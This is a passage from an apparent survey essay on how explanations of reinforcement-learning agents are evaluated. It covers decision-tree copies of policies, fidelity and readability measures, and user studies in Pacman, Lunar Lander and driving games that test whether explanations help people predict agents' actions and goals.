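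Their method, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much the worst move there would lose, which is the state's value under the original policy minus the Q-value of the worst available action. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states for its summaries by essentially the same gap. In the small treasure grid, the gap is by far the largest at D2. If the agent visits B2, C2 and D2 equally often, D2 makes up about 67 per cent of VIPER's training sample instead of a third, so training strongly favours a tree that gets the move beside the pits right.

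The weights are based on the worst possible mistake, but the actual loss from a disagreement is the value of the state minus the original's Q-value for the action the copy takes. Bastani and colleagues proved that the expected sum of these losses over the states the copy itself visits equals the original's return minus the copy's. In the 50-move grid, the single mistake loses 10 − (−5) = 15 points, which is the difference between the two returns.

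VIPER produced trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played a version of Pong perfectly, using the positions of objects instead of the screen image. These trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### When the copy plays better than the original

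Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, reported both return and fidelity. They recorded 1,000 episodes from each original agent and trained three kinds of copy on all the recorded states: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest, while linear regression computes a single sum and rounds it to the number of an action. The table gives each copy's return in Lunar Lander as a percentage of the original agent's, for original agents trained with three common algorithms.

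| Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities. The left engine is action 1, the main engine is action 2 and the right engine is action 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

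For the DQN agent, the tree chose the same action as the original in 78.0 per cent of states and logistic regression did so in 73.0 per cent. However, the tree earned less than half of the original's return, while logistic regression earned almost twice the original's return. These extreme percentages suggest that the original's return was low, so the difference in points may be smaller than they imply. Qian and colleagues concluded that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

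That is reasonable for someone who wants to use the copy in place of the original. For someone who wants to understand the original, a copy that lands far better is misleading, because it leaves out whatever makes the original land badly. Equal returns don't show that a copy matches the original either, since two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. All the copies in *ReShap* learned only from states the original visited. Training the tree on states it reached itself might have improved its return.

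A high fidelity score can also be trivial. In Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with no questions matches it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treated this case as uninformative. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. For example, a fidelity of 80 per cent means little if the agent chooses one action 80 per cent of the time. Reporting how often the agent takes its most common action would make such scores easier to interpret.

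*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), the forerunner of *ReShap*, had already shown that fidelity and performance can diverge. It extended SILVER, a method for tasks with two actions, to tasks with more. Qian and Zhao computed Shapley values for each state, sorted the states into as many clusters as there were actions, and picked one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. The original policy supplied the correct action for these states. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of clusters, so the copies learned from just 36 states. One of these copies had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but performed poorly, while a tree for another game, RoadRunner, outperformed the original policy despite a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent. *ReShap* used all the recorded states instead of the boundary states.

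### Scoring readability without readers

Researchers often measure how readable a tree is by its number of nodes or by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 endpoints, which is a lot to read, but a reader can work out any single decision by answering at most ten questions.

Kohler and colleagues proposed a score for each of these tasks. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the size of the policy in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first translated every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type had nearly the same scores however many parameters they contained.

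Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 copies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees were more readable than neural networks by the time score, but networks could be more readable than trees of similar size by the byte score. The researchers did not test any readers themselves, but considered the scores validated because the scores led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. The studies they cite found trees easier to understand than equations, which supports the time score. For the byte score, they rely on Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

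One of their examples shows what both scores miss. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The copy computes three sums from the car's position p and velocity v and chooses the action with the largest:

push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

do not push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at 0.01 gives sums of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the copy pushes right. If the car rolls left at the same speed, the sums are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the copy pushes left. The copy roughly follows a sensible strategy of pushing the way the car is already moving, so that it swings higher each time. A reader could do the arithmetic correctly without noticing this strategy. Shuffling the nine numbers would ruin it but hardly change either score.

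The scores also do not depend on what the variables mean. The trees for Lunar Lander in *ReShap* test speed and angle, while those for Ms. Pac-Man test whether "F13" is at most 0.81. F13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. They also cut the printed trees off at a depth of three to make them legible, but calculated fidelity and return for the full trees, so the scores do not apply to the trees a reader sees.

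### Reading the tree is not understanding the agent

Both projects asked people to read a decision tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 for *ReShap*. In each study, participants received a tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent and had to work out which action it gave for each of four states. The researchers recorded participants' answers and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

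One of the questions in *ReShap* gives feature 12 as about 6,893, feature 4 as 765 and feature 2 as 6,188. These are the features that the tree in the SILVER study asks about. Its first question is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, the next is whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, and the last is whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. The answer is yes each time, so the tree chooses action 7. A participant could get this right without knowing that the game has ghosts in it. (The new tree in *ReShap* starts with features 13, 7 and 11, and its thresholds there are all below 21. The participants therefore appear to have worked with the old tree, although the paper presents the questions as based on the new one.)

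The task measures whether people can follow a tree, not whether they understand the original agent, because the correct answer is whatever the tree chooses. Someone who perfectly follows a tree with 54.7 per cent fidelity would score 100 per cent on this task but predict the original's action only 54.7 per cent of the time. A test of understanding would have to ask what the original does, include states where the tree chooses a different action, and compare the answers with those of people who have not seen the tree.

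### Measuring logical rules without users

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* applies a different set of measures to copies of policies written as logical rules. Inductive logic programming finds rules that account for a set of examples. Here, each example pairs facts about a state with the action the agent took, and a program called ILASP looks for the shortest rules that fit. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves, one rule it found was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

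The main measure, the activation rate, covers one action at a time:

activation rate of action a = (times the agent took a and the rules gave a) / (times the agent took a)

In the warehouse, the rate for the whole rule set rose from around 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end, so the rules still missed most of what the robots did. They were most reliable for loading a shelf. Movements are harder to capture because a robot can get the same result in different ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once. Breaking the rate down by action shows which parts of the copy a reader can rely on, which an average would hide.

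But the activation rate doesn't count false alarms, where a rule recommends an action the agent doesn't take. Several rules can apply in the same state, and a rule that always recommended "forward" would have a rate of 100 per cent for that action. Also reporting the share of a rule's recommendations that the agent follows would reveal these errors.

Two other measures compare sets of rules. Syntactic distance depends on how many conditions the sets share, and semantic distance on how often they give the same actions in the same states. As the two warehouse robots trained, the semantic distance between their rules generally fell while the syntactic distance hardly changed. The rules increasingly gave the same actions but based them on different conditions, which is a reason not to treat any one set as the explanation for a robot's behaviour.

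These measures need no participants, but they still depend on human judgement because a researcher chooses which facts the rules can include. The paper leaves for future work the question of whether the rules help users.

### Policies that are readable from the start

If the agent's own policy is readable, there is no copy to compare with it. Saulières counted 54 works on learning a readable policy directly and 34 on training a readable copy. The 54 include 20 works on policies that divide a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on making the policy interpretable.

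The case for training a tree directly is that extracting one from a trained policy means optimising one policy and interpreting another, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out. It describes SYMPOL, a direct method introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). SYMPOL trains a decision tree with the same kind of gradient-based method used for neural networks, so the tree people read is the one that acts. In several control tasks, including Lunar Lander, it earned much higher rewards than other ways of learning trees. A direct method can still create a copy that may differ from the original. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) mentions one that trains a tree with gradual transitions between branches and then approximates it with an ordinary tree.

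The main objection is that readable policies may not perform well enough on difficult tasks. Bastani and colleagues reported that an earlier method for training trees directly could not even handle Cart Pole. The copies made by Kohler and colleagues almost always matched the original on classic control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None of the copies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. Their trees were small, however, so a larger readable policy might still succeed.

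Simplicity doesn't always reduce performance. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. The best compromise between readability and performance was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in Lunar Lander. Verma and colleagues found that their driving programs could steer more smoothly than neural networks and transfer more easily to new environments. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes editable tree programs that match the original agents.

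If a readable policy performs as well as the network, an operator can use it instead, and its fidelity no longer matters. If none does, every readable copy must differ from the network somewhere, and Bastani and colleagues' proof implies that those differences account for all of the lost return. The copy is therefore wrong about at least some of the decisions that make the network worth using. It may still give a useful overview, but the reader needs to know where it fails, which a single fidelity score does not show.

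## Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

Researchers often run prediction studies to test whether people understand the agent itself, since following a decision tree only tests whether they can read the tree. Some participants see the agent act and get an explanation, others see it act without one, and all of them then predict what it will do in new situations. Researchers use the accuracy of these predictions to judge each participant's mental model, or internal picture of how the agent works, because they can't observe it directly.

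The treasure grid shows why the situations have to be new. Someone who sees the agent go right at B2 may conclude that it always heads for the large treasure or that it weighs treasure against risk, since both beliefs fit the move. If the experimenter adds a third pit in D2, people who expect the agent to chase the large treasure will still predict right, while people who expect it to weigh the risk will correctly predict left. If the experimenter chose at random who saw the explanation, and a larger share of those people than of the others predict left, the explanation has probably improved their mental models.

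The choice of test situations matters as much for testing prediction as for testing fidelity. Lage and colleagues, in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), asked people to study a summary of a policy and then predict the agent's actions in states the summary left out. They chose test states so that each action was correct equally often. Otherwise, someone who always gave the most common action would have scored well. In a grid world, they also avoided states with several equally good moves, where a sensible prediction could count as wrong.

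### Five tasks for developers

Gyevnar and Towers list five measures for explanations meant to help developers check or debug an agent. The examples in the table use the treasure grid.

| Measure | Example | What it rewards | How an explanation can give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the agent move from C2? | Following a single decision | It names the action |
| Overall goal | Is the agent after treasure, or only avoiding pits? | Grasping the behaviour as a whole | It describes the reward |
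| Sub-goal | Is the agent making for the middle row? | Grasping the next handful of moves | It names the sub-goal, though naming the next move or the final goal gives little away |
| State change | What would have to change for the agent to go left? | Knowing what the decision depends on | A counterfactual explanation often contains the answer |
| Time taken | How long does an answer take? | Explanations that are quick to absorb | There is no answer to give away, but people who guess are quick too |

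Next-action questions are easy to mark, but an agent may take thousands of actions in an episode, and predicting one of them correctly is weak evidence that a person understands the agent's plan. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also asking for the next several actions, or for the action the agent considers worst. To ask about goals, researchers train several agents on different rewards, so that they know the right answer for each. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, and researchers have to label them by hand. Questions about state changes favour readable policies such as decision trees, because a reader can follow a change through the tree and see which action the agent would take.

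A prediction task can't properly test an explanation that gives away the answer. For example, "The agent goes right because the large treasure is there" may be an excellent explanation, but it makes it pointless to ask what the agent will do next in that state. Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a group that gets no explanation. In some studies, they suggest, this group could get a plain description of the agent's next action, to show how well people do with that information alone.

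Most of the well-known comparisons ask about goals or priorities. Far fewer ask for the next move, and their results are less encouraging.

### Predicting the next move

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simplified strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects each turn, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. They tested 124 people at a university, none of whom was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, reward bars (a reward decomposition drawn as a bar chart), or both. At each of 14 decision points, participants first predicted the target and gave their reasons, then saw the agent's choice and any explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions.

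No group predicted best throughout, and none improved with practice. At four decision points, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing. Reward bars may have helped at one point where the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of the tank threatening a friendly unit. Most participants got this wrong, but 68 per cent of those who got it right had seen reward bars, while about half of all participants had seen them.

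At three decision points, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and how healthy the enemies were, and chose the wrong target. At every decision point, having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

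However, the same people gave better descriptions of the agent at the end of the session than people who had seen only the game. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Knowing that an agent maximises its future score can earn a participant marks for describing it, but isn't enough to predict which of four targets it will attack. Anderson and colleagues warn that averaging over such different situations cancels out the effects. With only 14 situations, an average would also depend heavily on how many easy ones the researchers had included.

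*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer et al., 2018) similarly found that saliency maps drawn over whole objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pacman agent would do, although the results varied widely between situations.

*Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study of Ms. Pacman, which Pierson also covered in a master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. The 232 participants each answered questions about two agents, using video summaries, explanations built from data on the agents' play, or both. They had to predict the agent's next moves, pick out regions of the maze that mattered to it, identify risks and judge its overall ability. The explanations built from data led to more correct answers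 than the videos, though which helped more depended on the context. Every group had some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without one.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

The video summaries in that study came from a modified version of HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks states by importance, defined as the gap between a state's highest and lowest Q-values. Two invented moments from Pacman illustrate which states it ranks highly. Pacman eats pills in a maze and has to avoid the ghosts, except for a short time after he eats a power pill, when they turn blue and he can eat them for extra points.

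| Situation | Q left | Q right | Q up | Q down | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ghost on the left | 2 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| Blue ghost on the right | 31 | 40 | 32 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

If importance is the gap between the best and the worst action, a summary with room for one moment would show the dangerous ghost, because moving left would be a disaster. Using the gap between the best and the second-best action, it would show the blue ghost instead, because three moves are about equally good at avoiding the dangerous one. Researchers have used both formulas. Some chose the second-best action for Pacman because the game has redundant moves that always get low Q-values, which would make the gap to the worst action uninformative. The formula can therefore determine whether viewers see an agent mainly escaping danger or taking opportunities.

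*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes the rest of the procedure. In the original version, the agent plays 50 episodes while the program keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 states to show what led up to the choice and what followed. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. This allows a less important moment to stay if it differs enough from the others. The importance formula comes from work on teaching, where a trained agent with a limited number of hints had to decide when to advise an untrained one.

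In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether this selection helps people. They trained three Pacman agents: one on the normal score, one rewarded only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being eaten. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS clips or randomly picked clips of the agent's play, with or without saliency maps laid over the video. Participants then chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and decided which agent in each of three pairs should play on their behalf.

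People who saw random clips chose the better agent in an average of 1.63 of the three pairs, barely more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, the average was 2.10. HIGHLIGHTS also raised the score for choosing the right objects from 1.50 to 2.50. Adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS left both scores almost unchanged. Adding them to random clips seemed to help people choose between agents, though the gain was not statistically significant. Their score for choosing objects, however, fell from 1.50 to 0.73. The researchers had planned to test only for improvements, so they did not check whether this drop was statistically significant.

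Saliency maps are hard to read in a moving video, and most participants didn't mention them when explaining their answers. Some people in pilot studies also misread widely spread attention as a sign of a careful agent, when the agent had not yet learned what to look at.

HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make it hard to compare agents. Amitai and Amir point out in *I Don't Think So* (2021) that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that count as important for both, so their summaries will look alike. If the summaries show different parts of the game, viewers cannot tell what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

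### Working out what an agent wants

Saliency maps show which parts of the input influence an agent's actions, but people still have to infer which rewards it prioritizes. Reward bars show these priorities more directly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested reward bars with 159 people on Pacman and 127 on a driving game. Participants saw moments of the agent's behavior chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as eating power pills and eating normal pills, they said which one the agent prioritized or whether it gave both equal priority.

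Reward bars improved the answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and less than the bars did. The bars helped more even though people who got them saw only a still image of each moment, while the others saw a short video.

But the test suited reward bars unusually well, and perhaps too well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. The bars are labeled with the rewards that the questions ask about, so participants can often find the answer by comparing the bars' heights. A question about the agent's next move in an unfamiliar part of the maze would be a harder test, because participants would have to apply what they had learned about the agent's priorities.

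In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tried a type of explanation that works for agents somebody else has already trained. They sorted screenshots by the action the agent chose and trained a neural network to alter a screenshot from one group so that it looks as if it belongs to another. For example, if the altered screenshot has no ghost and the agent would then take the direct route to a pill, a viewer can infer that the agent had been avoiding the ghost.

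Participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS states from each of three Pacman agents. One group saw only these states, one also saw the new counterfactual images, and one also saw images from an older method. Participants then picked up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent. They scored a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and picking Pacman himself didn't affect the score. The average score out of three was 0.80 for the group that saw only the states, 1.18 for the group with the older images and 1.65 for the group with the new images.

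The result is encouraging, but a good score on this task doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In separate tests on these agents, the new images led to the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, and the older ones 20 to 28 per cent. If the images in the user study were typical, many of them incorrectly showed what would change the agent's decision, yet people still learned something from them about its goals.

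The other complication is how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per group and removed anyone who didn't look at any counterfactual images for at least one agent, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with the new images, two from the group with the older ones and nobody from the group without images. Nobody in the last group could be removed for not looking at images, so inattentive participants may have stayed in that group while similar people were removed from the others.

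Understanding the agents' goals better did not help people choose between agents. Participants had to say which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer, and neither kind of image improved their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know which strategy scores well in the game. Many assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but a more aggressive one can score many points by eating blue ghosts.

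In his dissertation, Huber compares the three Pacman studies by the share of the maximum score that participants reached on questions about strategy: 37 per cent with saliency maps, 50 per cent with counterfactual images and 60 per cent with reward bars. (The 50 per cent appears to be a slip, since 1.65 out of 3 is 55 per cent.) He takes this as evidence that explanations built into an agent work better than those added after training. But the percentages come from different tasks, and some were easier to guess than others. Ticking one or two of the six objects at random would earn a point about one time in ten in the counterfactual study, while guessing among the three possible answers in the reward-bar study would be right one time in three. Relative to guessing, the counterfactual images may have done as well as the reward bars or better, but only a study that tests both on the same questions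 could settle this.

### One explanation or two

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) found the clearest benefit from combining explanations. Its method, COViz, makes a simulated car take its second-best action once and then follow its policy for seven more steps. A video shows the actual and alternative courses side by side. The researchers had to replace the HIGHLIGHTS formula for selecting states because the car usually returned to its original course straight after the forced action, so the two courses looked almost identical. They instead selected states by the difference in value between the two courses' final states.

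Participants watched four scenarios for each of three agents and said which of two rewards each agent prioritized, such as high speed or changing lanes. The table gives the share of correct answers. In the first experiment (115 people), each participant saw one kind of explanation. In the second (49 people), each participant saw all three kinds, one per agent.

| Explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
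|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was about 20 percentage points better than either explanation alone in the first experiment and 15 to 23 points better in the second. The two may have worked well together because the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the video shows what that means on the road. In the second experiment the combination always came last, after participants had some practice, but the first experiment did not have this problem and gave nearly the same result.

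It is less clear whether COViz or reward bars help on their own. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, which is plausible if participants could choose either of two rewards or answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the study by Septon and colleagues. If they had to choose one of the rewards, guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, and only COViz and reward bars together did better than that.

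Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars had helped much less. Septon and colleagues found no overall advantage over showing the bars for randomly chosen moments, though they saw signs of one when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55 per cent of people with both explanations ranked the two correctly, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw the bars with random moments, but the margins of error overlap. In a similar case in Pacman, 31 per cent of people with both explanations answered correctly, no better than guessing among three answers.

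These results are compatible with the overload that Anderson and colleagues observed. Their participants had to predict one move under a time limit by combining six reward bars for each possible action with saliency maps for every bar. Here, participants could work out the drivers' priorities from three bars per action and a short video, and could go back to the explanations while answering. A second explanation seems most likely to help when it gives people information that the question requires and the first explanation lacks, and when they have time to use both.

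Leaving information out of an explanation can also make it less effective. People often explain something by describing only how it differs from a familiar case. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with contrastive ones, which describe only how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Contrastive explanations leave out what the two policies share, so the reader has to keep referring back to the other policy.

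### Who takes part, and what the comparison is

Anderson and colleagues recruited on campus, but participants in the other Pacman and driving studies mostly came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants typically earned three to five dollars plus a bonus for correct answers. This is a reasonable way to test explanations meant for the general public, but the tasks that Gyevnar and Towers describe are for developers, who may read the same explanation quite differently. In the saliency-map study, participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to choose better between agents when they had the maps. Each group included only four or five such people, which is too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the result is a reason to run a study with them.

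Researchers who use familiar games don't have to teach complicated rules, but participants can then predict from their own experience. Someone who has played Pacman will expect an agent to run from ghosts, with or without an explanation. If the agent plays sensibly, this expectation raises the score of the group without explanations and leaves less room for explanations to help. The same experience can mislead people when the agent has unusual goals. Anderson and colleagues built a new game, but 78 per cent of their participants had at least ten hours' experience with games of that type.

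The groups are large enough to detect big effects but not small ones. Huber, Demmler and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. To detect a difference half as large, they would have needed about four times as many. When COViz and reward bars don't differ significantly with about 30 people per group, one may still be noticeably better.

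The small number of agents is a more serious limitation. The studies with questions about goals each used three or four agents per game, usually with a handful of moments from each, and Anderson and colleagues used only one agent. With a thousand more participants, researchers could estimate more precisely how well an explanation works for those agents and moments, but not whether it works for others. Training more agents would be more useful, and it is easy in games this simple.

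What the control group sees also differs from study to study. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, it saw HIGHLIGHTS states, which help people on their own, so the study measured only what the images added. In the COViz study, it saw a summary of moments chosen by how much the agent's choice changed the outcome. Other studies gave the control group randomly chosen clips, or nothing beyond the game itself. None of these studies let a group watch full episodes for as long as the others spent studying explanations. Summaries exist because people don't have time to watch an agent at length, so this comparison would show whether they are worth using.

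More recent studies have adapted the method to new questions, and the choice of comparison still matters. *From Actions to Words* (2025) set out to compare written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos by having participants match summaries to short clips of three agents. One of the agents acted at random, which probably makes it easier to identify than the other two. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how several agents coordinate. The alternative was a separate diagram for each agent, so participants had to work out cooperation by comparing the diagrams.

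*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studied people who give an agent feedback and then judge whether it has improved. They tend to assume that feedback always helps. Demonstrations contrasting the agent's behaviour before and after the update made their judgements more accurate and helped them generalise about its policy.

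## Do people know when an explanation has helped them?

Asking participants whether an explanation helped them is much quicker than testing their predictions, which requires building a task with known right answers. But in many studies, people could not tell when they had understood an agent, so their ratings were not a good substitute for a test. Ratings do follow performance under some conditions.

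### What the questionnaires measure

Many researchers take their questions from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which offers one scale for satisfaction and one for trust. In the version reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants agree or disagree with eight statements on each scale. The satisfaction statements cover, among other things, whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and helps the reader understand how the system works.

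Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. They recommend measuring actual understanding in other ways, such as asking people to predict what the system will do or to draw a diagram of how it works. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations produce better mental models. A researcher who reports a high satisfaction score as evidence of understanding assumes that this hypothesis is true.

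To check the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a marginally significant difference. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so the scale can probably identify an explanation that looks bad. The trial doesn't show whether people would also give a low score to a clear, detailed explanation that is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unvalidated and its results as exploratory. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024)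 says a questionnaire is valid only within the range of uses it has been tested for.

The trust scale is harder to interpret because a higher score isn't always better. One item on the scale states that the user can count on the system to be correct all the time. The agent in the treasure grid plays as well as possible and still ends up in a pit one time in five, so anyone who understands it should disagree with that statement. A good explanation could therefore lower the agent's trust score. Hoffman and colleagues wanted users to learn when to trust a system and when not to, and recommended measuring trust repeatedly during an experiment. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out that the scale alone cannot measure the effect of an explanation, so researchers have to build it into a larger procedure, such as comparing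 people with and without the explanation.

Trust may not be a single quantity. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on the most common trust questionnaire, which dates from 2000. The answers did not fit the single dimension that the questionnaire assumes, and suggested separate dimensions for trust and distrust. Hoffman and colleagues' scale includes a statement about being wary of the system and scores it in reverse, which treats wariness as a lack of trust. If their scale has the same problem, a user who relies on an agent while watching it closely could get the same average score as one who has no opinion.

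### The dispute over ratings

Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings show what people prefer but object to using them as proof that an explanation works. They say researchers often adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design, which can bias the results. Answers may also depend on who takes part and how a question is worded. Researchers then claim success without testing the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. Gyevnar and Towers would judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do.

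*CausalXRL* (2026) continues this practice. Its participants rated diagrams of the causes behind an agent's behaviour highly for understanding, satisfaction and sufficiency, which the paper takes as a sign that they found the explanations highly effective. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses more careful wording. Its 128 participants gave higher ratings when a language model explained charts about an AI system, and the paper calls these ratings "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust".

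There are still good reasons to ask people about the explanations they receive, however. Two explanations may lead to equally accurate answers even though one is exhausting to read. Some studies covered by the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) measure this effort with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and one combines self-reported effort with reading time and memory tests. Acceptance also matters, because an accurate explanation doesn't help people who refuse to work with the system. Hoffman and colleagues recall that doctors would not accept the diagnoses of early expert systems on faith, which led developers to add explanations. They suggest measuring acceptance by how easy it is to get people to adopt a system, which offers an alternative to ratings.

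Gyevnar and Towers argue that people's beliefs about how well they understand an agent should match their performance, which may be the best reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy. A developer who misreads an agent may check again before releasing it if they feel unsure, but may not if they feel certain. Accuracy scores alone don't measure how certain the developer feels.

### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

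In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of data. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned a point for each dot it ate, and another for each power pill and each blue ghost. The third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

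The researchers recruited 100 participants online in North America and the UK. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, participants saw one moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and chose the agent's goal from the four descriptions. The videos showed what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The reward forecasts described, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the next action. One was a sentence that named the action, and the other was a SARFA saliency map that highlighted what influenced it.

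| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Someone guessing would have a 25 per cent chance of getting each answer right, and about five in 100 people guessing would get at least three right. By the standard of at least three right answers, only the videos helped many people.

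The explanations did not work equally well for every goal. With videos, participants recognised the agent that hunted power pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5 per cent. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. An agent that eats dots will also run into power pills, so a short clip may fit both goals. Participants identified the agent that tried to die in 45 of about 100 answers, which implies a rate of roughly 57 per cent for the agent that tried to survive.

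The forecasts beat chance overall, but most of the advantage came from one goal. Participants identified the agent that tried to die 50.5 per cent of the time, and averaged about 30 per cent on the other three. Only this agent ever expected negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. Someone who understood only that clue would always recognise this agent and would guess among three goals for the others, scoring 50 per cent overall. Participants scored 34.9 per cent, so many of them missed even this easy clue.

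With the sentences, participants did well only on the survivor, where they were right 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, so they would have been right about 36 per cent of the time for this agent even if the sentences had not helped them. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

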